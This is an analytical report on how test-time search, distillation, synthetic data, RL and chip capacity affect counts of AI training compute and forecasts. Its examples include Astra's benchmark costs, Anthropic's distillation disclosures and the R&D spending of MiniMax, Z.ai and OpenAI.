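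On problem 74, two of the six successes would have fit within a $100 limit, four within $200, and all six within $300. If the success rate at $100 is one in three, at least one of three separate $100 attempts would succeed about 70 per cent of the time, which is worse than one $300 attempt, judging by these six. Letting an agent continue can thus be better than restarting it, though the sample is tiny and the settings varied.

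All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main run. Dividing the difference by the three extra solutions gives about $67,000 each, but this is a poor estimate of the cost of another solution because some of the money was spent solving the same problems again. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) leaves a systematic test of larger budgets to future work.

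Astra also failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 other problems, about three attempts per problem. Three failures are weak evidence about any one problem, since a model with a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time. But if Astra typically had that chance, it would have solved about half of the 56 problems.

Writing a formal proof uses up part of the budget. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its written proof was 18 pages, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a result missing from Lean's library. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding solutions to ten open problems took about $2,000 of tokens. That estimate covers problems the model solved, and the model formalised its arguments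 only afterwards, so $200 per problem is not comparable with the cost per success on Epoch AI's fixed list.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The rise from two to 17 reflects differences in budgets and methods as well as any improvement in models, so it cannot be used as a growth rate for any one of these factors.

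### A higher score for less money on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 its developer, ARC Prize, published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the higher score cost $18,817 and the lower one $26,098, so a larger budget does not explain the gap.

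The runs differed in how Astra kept track of earlier work. Under the Standard harness, it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. In cases that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, but this does not explain the gap. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8 per cent for $40,705 under Standard and 99.9 per cent for $18,817 under Provider Adapter. Higher spending did not go with higher scores within the Standard harness either. Moving from the "medium" to the maximum setting raised the score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent, while the total cost fell from $48,090 to $26,098. The cost may have fallen because more reasoning before each move reduced the number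 of moves needed.

If forecasters fitted a line to earlier Standard scores and then added the 99.9 per cent score, they would treat a change in context management as progress in the model. They also can't use the two results to estimate a substitution rate between training and test-time compute, because the better result used less test-time compute.

### What a date has to specify

A forecast of when AI will be able to do a task needs to state the budget per attempt, the number of attempts, the harness, and how the system chooses an answer. Even benchmarks from one organisation use different rules. For another set of open maths problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives a limit of one million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem, with no dollar limit.

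For example, Astra solved Problem 571 in one of three attempts, and the successful attempt cost $617. If its true success rate is one in three, six attempts would give it about a 90 per cent chance of finding a proof. They would cost around $3,700 if failures cost as much as successes. A forecaster who allows $3,700 per problem would say that AI could reliably solve Problem 571 in September 2026. If the cost of the same work then fell tenfold a year, a forecaster who allows only $300 would give a date 13 months later.

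## Experiments on synthetic data and distillation

A developer can use a lot of test-time compute to search for an answer, then train the next model on it. The search then happens once, as part of training, instead of each time somebody asks a similar question. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one. In both cases, some of the compute behind a model's ability may be counted under a different model or another company.

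### Text and probabilities

A student model can train on text its teacher generated. As in pre-training, it sees one token at each position and learns to make that token more likely. It can instead train on the probability the teacher assigns to every possible token at each position.

When a teacher model completes "The capital of Australia is", its text gives the student only the word "Canberra". The teacher's probabilities might be 90 per cent for "Canberra", 6 per cent for "Sydney" and almost nothing for "banana", so a student trained on them also learns which wrong answers are more plausible. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, the student's error at that position is −Σ p log q, summed over the whole vocabulary. When the student trains on text alone, p is 1 for the written token and 0 for all others, which gives the usual pre-training error.

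A teacher model's probabilities take up far more space than its text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per number, storing every probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 200 petabytes. A developer can avoid storing them by running the teacher alongside the student, or can store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Both options require access to the teacher's probabilities, so a company that sees only another model's answers has to train on text.

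Both methods take about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, but a teacher model's chip utilisation is lower when it generates new text than when it processes existing text. At a third of the utilisation, generation takes three times as many chip-hours per token.

### Turning search into training data

A developer can turn search into training data by having a model attempt each problem many times, using a verifier to discard the failures, and training the next model on the rest. If the next model succeeds more often, it can supply data for harder problems in the following round. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way, by learning from its own searches.

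Suppose each attempt at a problem takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Finding one correct solution then takes 20 attempts on average, or 200,000 tokens. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on one takes 6, so the search uses almost seven times as much compute as training on the solution. Leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data would omit 87 per cent of the compute in this stage.

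Now suppose training on a million such solutions raises the success rate on new problems to 50 per cent. Solving a new problem then takes two attempts on average instead of 20, which saves 180,000 tokens. The search and training together use as much compute as generating 230 billion tokens, which the savings offset after about 1.3 million new problems. A forecaster who assumed that solving a problem would always take 20 attempts would be too pessimistic about later models.

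The verifier matters even more here than in ordinary search, because a mistake that would spoil one answer in search can affect many later answers when it enters the training data. If 5 per cent of the model's attempts are correct, a verifier that accepts 90 per cent of correct attempts and 2 per cent of wrong ones produces a training set in which about 30 per cent of the solutions are wrong. Problems that the model never solves add nothing to the training set, however much compute the developer uses on them.

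Repeating the cycle can also narrow the range of facts a model learns. If a fact appears on average in one of every million documents a model generates, and its successor trains on a million of those documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. A verifier can remove false statements but cannot restore missing facts, so developers need to keep adding real text or new problems. He et al. found that too many generated rollouts lowered performance, but they tested the mix of data for one training run, so their result doesn't show how fast performance would decline over several generations of models.

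### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how much compute distillation saves in pre-training. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities.

To separate the effects of teacher and student, the team varied one while fixing the other. In one set of runs, six teachers each taught students of many sizes, with four compute budgets for the students. In another, the students stayed the same while the size and training data of the teachers varied. A third set paired ten teachers with students of five sizes to cover a wider range. The fitted law is

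Lₛ = Lₜ + G × (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵞ

where Lₛ and Lₜ are the student's and teacher's errors on held-out text, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants. The student therefore starts from its teacher's error, plus a gap that shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer. The factor G depends on how good the teacher is:

G = Lₜ^(−c₀) × (1 + (Lₜ/(d₁L))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

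Here L is the error the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. As the teacher improves, Lₜ falls but G rises, because a very good teacher is harder for a small student to imitate. Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes the student worse. The teacher's size and training data affect the result only through Lₜ.

The law matched the measured errors to within about 1 per cent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. But because all its constants are positive, it always predicts a higher error for the student than for its teacher, and some students in the experiments had a lower one.

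The compute for one student is roughly

6ND + 2NₜD + 6NₜDₜ

where Nₜ is the number of parameters in the teacher and Dₜ is the number of tokens it trained on. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's outputs and the teacher's own training. Busbridge and colleagues used a more exact version, because attention takes a noticeable share of the arithmetic in small models.

If the developer already has a teacher, distillation gives a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Above that amount, ordinary training does at least as well. If the compute budget must also cover training the teacher, ordinary training always gives the better student. Training a teacher is therefore worthwhile only if the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers or teaching several students.

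The next table shows how a developer should divide a budget that covers all three costs.

| Student's parameters | Total budget | Best division |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 3 billion | Up to about 10²¹ FLOP | Mostly training the teacher |
| Up to about 3 billion | Above about 10²⁵ FLOP | Evenly between training the student and running the teacher, with much less for training the teacher |
| Above about 10 billion | Up to about 10²¹ FLOP | Mostly training the student |
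| Above about 10 billion | Above about 10²⁵ FLOP | Evenly between all three |

With a large compute budget, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. A bigger teacher would use more compute for every token the student trains on, so training a modest teacher for longer takes less compute overall. However, the rows for 10²⁵ FLOP are long extrapolations, because even a run that combined the study's largest model with the most data would take only about 4 × 10²² FLOP.

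The study also measured only how well models predict web text, which the student could have learned from directly. A teacher trained with RL may have abilities that are rare in any text the student could otherwise train on, so the case for distilling from such a teacher could be stronger.

### Distilling a reasoner or running RL on the student

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares reinforcement learning (RL) with distillation on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. Large-scale RL brought the base model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. DeepSeek also distilled R1, its larger reasoning model, into the same base. The distilled model did significantly better than the RL-trained one on every benchmark.

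DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, while RL on a small model takes enormous compute and may still perform worse than distillation. It added that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. The comparison shows that a student model gains more from a good teacher than from its own RL, but the whole process still takes a lot of compute because DeepSeek first had to train the teacher, R1.

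A test on 7-billion-parameter models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests why the teacher helped. The test measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. A student distilled from R1 had clearly higher coverage than its base model, however many attempts they were given. The paper argues that RL, by contrast, only makes a model produce more often the solutions its base model could already find with enough attempts. The student learned methods from R1's written reasoning that it would not have found alone.

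If this holds for larger models, a developer that trains a model only on its own filtered attempts will hit the same limit as RL. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about frontier models, which have stronger base models and much longer RL runs. Still, they are a reason for forecasters not to assume that a smaller company could reproduce a distilled model's abilities with the same compute and no teacher.

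### Phi-4 and Llama 4

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of the text that Microsoft used to train phi-4. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes synthetic data as better than ordinary text in some respects, because it can introduce difficult material in manageable steps and resembles the answers the model will later have to write. Microsoft also trained phi-4 on filtered human text and used such text as a starting point for generating synthetic data.

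Epoch AI estimates that data generation took only about 25 per cent of phi-4's pre-training compute budget, so including it raises the model's total only modestly. Including the compute used to train GPT-4o could raise the total much more, but OpenAI built that model for its own customers, so it would make little sense to count all of its training compute towards phi-4.

The same question arises when one company trains both the teacher and the student, as Meta did with Llama 4. According to Epoch AI, Meta distilled the small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. A count of Meta's total compute includes Behemoth's training, but a count for either student may not. Epoch AI notes that Meta technically "codistilled" one of the students, Maverick, which means training it alongside its teacher. This can save compute because the forward passes from the teacher's own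 training can also provide the student's targets.

### One student, several totals

Training a hypothetical student model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Its teacher has 500 billion active parameters, so computing probabilities for the same tokens takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the teacher on about 17 trillion tokens took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

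| What the count includes | FLOP for one student |
|---|---|
| The student's training | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Plus the teacher's outputs | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Plus a fifth of the teacher's training, if five students share it | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Plus all of the teacher's training | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |

The largest total is almost 13 times the smallest. The figure for five students assumes that the teacher runs separately for each one. If all five train on the same text and the developer stores the teacher's probabilities, the developer can also divide the compute used to produce those outputs among the students, and the total for each falls to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

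If the teacher had to generate the 20 trillion tokens rather than process existing ones, counting chip-hours instead of FLOP would make its outputs the largest item, ahead of its own training. At a third of the usual utilisation, generating the tokens would take as many chip-hours as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training.

### What student-only counts do to a forecast

Suppose that ordinary training would need 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this student. A forecaster who counts only the student's 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would conclude that better algorithms had made training five times more efficient. Adding the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs reduces the gain to about 1.15 times. With all of the teacher's training added as well, the whole process uses two and a half times as much compute as ordinary training. If the developer runs the teacher separately for each student, distillation saves compute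 only if the teacher has at least 13 students, or enough other uses to account for the rest of its training compute.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI. This looks like an efficiency gain of about 30 times only if the teacher's training is left out. Including it brings the total to 103 per cent of the original compute, for a slightly weaker model. DistilBERT's lasting advantage is that it has 40 per cent fewer parameters and so takes less compute to run.

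Many forecasts multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. If the compute series covers a developer's whole fleet, it already includes the teacher's compute. If the forecaster then estimates efficiency from the student's compute alone, the teacher's contribution is counted again as an algorithmic gain. The predicted date will be too early unless both series have the same scope.

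Student-only counts are also misleading about companies that follow the frontier. A follower that trains the example student on another company's outputs uses only 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of its own. If it has only that much compute, it can build the student now. Without a teacher, it would need five times as much for ordinary training, which would take another 14 months to reach if its compute grows fourfold a year. The follower still depends on the frontier company's compute, so a forecast of slower progress at the frontier should usually predict slower progress for the follower too.

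*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes other ways a follower can save compute. It can read publications, hear rumours, infer from a model's behaviour how its developer built it, or simply learn that something is possible. It should then need fewer experiments and be able to spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs. Of two Chinese companies, MiniMax has spending that fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, but they put little weight on this because the model could have learned the name from AI-written text on the web.

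### Anthropic's disclosures about Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using Claude to improve their own models without permission. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using evidence such as network addresses and account data.

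Anthropic says that such campaigns collect Claude's answers to train on directly, or use Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for RL. DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against rubrics. Followers could therefore use a frontier model to reduce how many tasks and verifiers they have to build themselves, as well as how much training data they have to produce.

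The reported volumes later grew. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million to Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, in June and July. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help develop RL environments and research model architectures, and a count of distilled tokens would not include that help.

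These figures do not translate directly into compute because exchanges vary in length. If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 750 billion tokens. Training the 50-billion-parameter student on them once would take 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 per cent of the compute for its run in the example above. If Claude, the teacher, had 100 billion active parameters, which is only a guess, writing the answers would have taken a similarly small 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

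Anthropic argues that observers wrongly treat these companies' fast progress as proof that US controls on chip exports don't work. It says the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale requires advanced chips. The arithmetic supports the second claim only weakly, because collecting and training on this much text takes little compute compared with building the base model. A follower still needs many chips for pre-training, its own RL and serving its customers.

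It is harder to establish how much Claude's answers improved the Chinese models. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, including in areas the exchanges barely covered. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has long supported export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. An outsider could check that conclusion only by comparing versions of the same model trained with and without Claude's answers.

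None of the three companies named in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (Gokce, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from its own strength in science and technology. Anthropic's September report does not clearly support Kratsios's claim. It says only one distillation case involved Fable, and Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to distill Fable but gave up and turned to an older model.

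China's commerce ministry called the US government's accusations groundless on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It did not address Anthropic's figures. If American companies do distill Chinese models, counts of the American developers' compute may also leave out the teacher models.

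## Company records: where the compute and the hardware go

A developer's accounts include what it spends on chips to train teacher models, test ideas on small models and do runs it later abandons, all of which is left out of the compute count for a released model. Few AI companies publish such accounts, but MiniMax and Z.ai did when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared the two companies' reported R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of their final training runs, and added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

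| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest, between 77 and 90 per cent, paid for experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research.

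### From FLOP to dollars

The listing documents give total spending on R&D compute but not the cost of each final run. Denain and Wu therefore started from estimates of each model's training FLOP and converted them:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a GPU-hour

The peak rate is in FLOP per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. They assumed that both Chinese companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak rate as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. For pre-training they assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2.25 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 1.1 million GPU-hours and cost $2.5 million. Across the full ranges, the cost would be between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

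To estimate how this uncertainty affects the shares, they simulated 50,000 combinations of utilisation and price. Each simulation used the same utilisation and price for every model, because they expect both to depend more on the period than on the model. An error in either assumption therefore doesn't average out across a company's models.

Denain and Wu give two different utilisation ranges for RL, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. They don't say which one they used to calculate the published shares of spending on final runs, and the article carries no correction. An RL FLOP costs about three times as much at the middle of the lower range as at the middle of the higher one. If RL did a tenth of the FLOP in a typical final run, and the published shares use the higher range, switching to the lower one would make final runs about 44 per cent more expensive.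 Their share of spending would rise from 12 to 18 per cent at Z.ai and from 23 to 33 per cent at MiniMax, still a minority at both companies.

A company pays for most of a model's development before releasing it, so Denain and Wu compared each period of spending with models released one quarter later. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with models released in 2025. The choice of lag matters when budgets grow quickly. If spending doubles every year, moving the window one quarter later raises the total by 19 per cent.

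MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain. The median estimate is $18 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu put this at about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training compute for 2025, but $18 million would be 56 per cent of the $32 million implied by a 22.6 per cent share. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, which is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo.

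Z.ai's total is also incomplete because it covers fees for outside computing services but not R&D on hardware that the company owns. The true share for final runs could therefore be below 12.3 per cent.

Shares of FLOP would probably differ from these shares, because experiments usually achieve lower utilisation than final runs. Researchers wait between runs, debug software and restart failed jobs. If OpenAI's other R&D achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would account for 17.5 per cent of the FLOP, compared with 9.6 per cent of the spending.

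With these shares, a company could also make its final run much larger without increasing its budget. If it raised the share for final runs from 10 to 30 per cent, it could train a model with three times the compute on the same chips. It could do this only once, and it would have to cut its other research by more than a fifth.

### What developers have disclosed about RL

The best evidence of how much of a training run's compute went to RL is a report of GPU-hours for each stage, which DeepSeek and Reflection have both published. Other companies have offered a launch chart or a sentence in an announcement, and analysts have made estimates. Accounts of total R&D spending don't show RL's share of a training run.

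| Model | RL or post-training compared with pre-training | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | RL took 4% as many GPU-hours | Company record |
| Reflection's Beam | RL took 220% as many GPU-hours | Company record |
| xAI's Grok 4 | RL about equal, unit unclear | Marketing chart |
| Cursor's Composer 1.5 | Post-training used more compute | Company statement without figures |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | Post-training about 5% | Analysts' estimate |
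| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Post-training probably under 5% at launch | Analysts' estimate |

DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3, the base model, took 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours. The RL that turned it into R1-Zero ran on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. This contradicts Epoch AI's estimate that the RL used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A fifth of V3's pre-training compute is about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. To do that in 101,000 GPU-hours, each GPU would have had to sustain 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, almost twice the H800's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic.

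If the RL ran at a third of pre-training's utilisation, it used about 1.3 per cent as many FLOP as pre-training. R1-Zero's large improvement on a mathematics competition would then have taken far less RL compute than the estimate implied. That would strengthen the case that early RL can improve performance much more per FLOP than extra pre-training.

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which the bar for RL was as tall as the one for pre-training. xAI didn't publish the GPU-hours or token counts needed to check the chart. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's total training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the bars represent FLOP, RL accounts for half of that. If they represent GPU-hours, and RL had a third of pre-training's utilisation, RL accounts for a quarter.

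Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said in 2026 that post-training Composer 1.5 had taken more compute than pre-training its base model. Without knowing either amount, a forecaster can't tell whether this was a large RL campaign or an ordinary one on a small base model.

The estimates for Qwen and Gemini come from Kourabi and Patel, who follow the industry closely but do not show their calculations. They describe most Chinese developers in January 2026 as still early in scaling RL. They also think Google increased post-training for Gemini 3, though it still did little compared with other leading developers.

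The two company records, from early 2025 and 2026, differ by a factor of more than 50. This difference is not an industry growth rate, because the records come from different companies with different aims. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero mainly to solve problems with checkable answers, while Reflection wanted agents that could work for hours.

### OpenAI's fleet grew while its training run probably shrank

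OpenAI shows how far a final-run count can diverge from a company's total compute. Epoch AI calls it the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, which OpenAI gave as the electrical power of its data centres. That power rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to roughly 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using assumptions about which chips OpenAI rented. By this estimate, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year.

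Yet GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI scaling up post-training on a smaller model. Kourabi and Patel go further, saying that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They credit RL and other post-training with 18 months of improvement while OpenAI struggled with pre-training, a problem they say it has since fixed. Epoch AI was less sure that o1 was built on GPT-4o.

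Total training compute can fall from one model to the next even while RL compute grows rapidly, if the newer model has a smaller base. For example, if pre-training GPT-5's base had taken a fifth as much compute as GPT-4.5's whole training run (an invented figure), OpenAI could have used almost four times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, and GPT-5's total would still have been smaller than GPT-4.5's.

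The fleet figures don't show what the extra chips were used for. They include chips that serve customers but probably exclude those Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including these would add around 25 per cent. It also cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

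There is less evidence about Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, but it comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, a competitor. Epoch AI's own figures are at least a million H100-equivalents for Anthropic and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI. Google and Meta own more chips than any of these three, but divide them among language models, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

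None of these totals separates experiments, data generation and RL. If a fleet grows fourfold, its RL compute may have grown fourfold too, but it could also have grown fortyfold. RL that used 1 per cent of the original fleet could grow fortyfold and still use only 10 per cent of the new one. The latest estimate that separates a leading developer's final training runs from its other R&D covers OpenAI in 2024, before it released any GPT-5 model.

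R&D compute now also includes the coding agents that researchers use for part of their work, which a count of training runs leaves out. OpenAI researchers' spending on such agents has recently been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The estimate is based on the prices that customers pay, so it doesn't measure what the chips cost OpenAI. That growth cannot last, since a year of it would multiply spending by about 4,000. But if agents started at 0.1 per cent of R&D compute, five months of doubling would bring them above 3 per cent.

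### Capacity to run agents grew faster than arithmetic

H100-equivalents measure how much arithmetic a fleet can do, but agents and RL rollouts also depend on how much data chips can store and how quickly they can move it. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold by the second quarter of 2026. Their combined peak 8-bit arithmetic rate grew 2.6×, while their capacity to run agents grew 4.6×.

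The 2.6 figure comes from multiplying the number of chips of each type by their peak rate and adding up the results. For the 4.6 figure, Li used an Inference Performance Index, explained in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, taking account of memory and communication between chips as well as peak rate. Each request in the standard workload has 262,000 tokens of earlier context, which the chip has already processed and stored, and about 1,000 new tokens. The Russian technology site iXBT describes these details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

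Suppose a model stores 50 kilobytes for each token of context, so that one such request occupies about 13 gigabytes. If the model's parameters take up 80 gigabytes, a chip with 140 gigabytes of memory has room for four requests, and a chip with 280 gigabytes has room for 15. Doubling the memory almost quadruples the number of agents the chip can hold, even if it does no more arithmetic per second.

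Real chips also differ in memory speed, connections and support for low-precision numbers. In Li's model, an Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the inference capacity of the older H200. The Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, made up half of the fleet's peak arithmetic in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its capacity to run agents. The 90 per cent range for growth in that capacity, 4.2 to 5.1 times, reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies bought.

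That range doesn't cover errors in the index itself. When Epoch AI checked the index with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would be unaffected. But if all Blackwell chips did and older chips didn't, growth could be as low as 2.9 times, close to the 2.6 times for arithmetic. Some difference in that direction is plausible because newer chips often have less mature software, but a single check on one chip isn't enough to tell how large it is.

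The choice of unit also changes which part of RL limits the rest. Suppose an RL system uses four GPUs to generate rollouts for each one that updates the model, and its owner replaces them with a fleet that generates 4.6 times as fast and updates 2.6 times as fast. The new fleet could handle about four times as many rollouts, but updates would take 31 per cent of the chip time instead of 20 per cent. A forecaster who counted H100-equivalents would expect only 2.6 times as many rollouts, while one who counted inference capacity alone would expect 4.6 times as many. For pre-training, which depends mainly on arithmetic, 2.6 would be the better estimate of the speedup.

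The 4.6-fold annual growth in total capacity is a poor rate to extrapolate over several years. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, and if additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will slow towards 3.3 times a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* also reports that moving from GB300 to its successor, VR200, should raise capacity per GPU by only about 2.2 times. Epoch AI estimates that the arithmetic capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023.

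The same hardware can look much better or worse depending on the unit. NVIDIA claims that GB300 systems can run up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as H200 systems. This is the vendor's best case, for one model held to fixed speed targets. Requests in the benchmark average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the context in Li's workload. The figure of 20 can't replace Li's figure of eight, which is per GPU, but it could matter to a developer limited by electricity.

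*Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) concluded that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them. RL rollouts and customers' requests can run on the same chips, so a developer short of capacity has to divide them between training and serving customers.

### Memory and processors

Coding sessions show why agents need so much memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, built a hardware test from recordings of Claude Code sessions that users agreed to share. Its *AgentX v1.0 methodology* reports a median request of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The last request in the paper's example session reuses 234,900 stored tokens, processes 1,600 new ones and generates 390. Without the stored context, the chips would have to process about 120 times as many tokens for that request.

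Saving this arithmetic takes more memory, because the system has to keep each session's context while the agent waits for a command to finish. Long sessions can fill the fast memory attached to the chip, and SemiAnalysis describes systems that move part of the context to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. Retrieving it takes time, so moving it there makes room for more agents only if the software manages the transfers efficiently.

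Memory also accounted for nearly two-thirds of component costs for AI chips by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Evidence about ordinary processors, which run the environments, is much weaker. Kourabi and Patel report that infrastructure at developers such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi, can run more than 10,000 environments at once. In He and colleagues' experiments, environments and tests worked for about two and a half minutes per software rollout. If a rollout lasts 20 minutes, and each environment needs two processor cores while working and 4 gigabytes of memory throughout, 10,000 environments would use only about 2,600 cores on average but would occupy 40 terabytes of memory while open. Peaks would need more cores, for example when many rollouts reach their final tests together.

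Tom's Hardware's *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* describes a surge of interest in processors for agents but finds no solid, repeatable test of them. Tom's Hardware is still developing its own. The benchmark behind NVIDIA's claim can't serve as such a test, because it simulates each command with a median delay of one second and applies the same delays to every system. In He and colleagues' software tasks, the average command took 6.3 seconds.

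Their measurements remain the best available evidence that slow environments leave GPUs idle during RL, but their models had at most 14 billion parameters. If a larger model takes longer to write each command, the same environment delay will be a smaller share of the rollout. Faster chips increase that share. If a GPU upgrade cuts writing time from 20 minutes to five and the environment still takes two and a half minutes, the delay's share rises from 11 to 33 per cent.

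## Estimates from published performance curves: better training or longer thinking

Company records show how much compute some developers used for RL, but not how much it improved their models. Measuring that directly would require training a frontier model several times with different amounts of RL, which only its developer could do. Outsiders instead compare the scores of released models and read slopes from the charts that developers publish. They disagree about how much of reasoning models' improvement came from RL making them better at a given answer length, and how much came from writing far longer answers. The developer pays for better training once, but longer answers raise the cost of every use.

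### The gain expressed as pre-training compute

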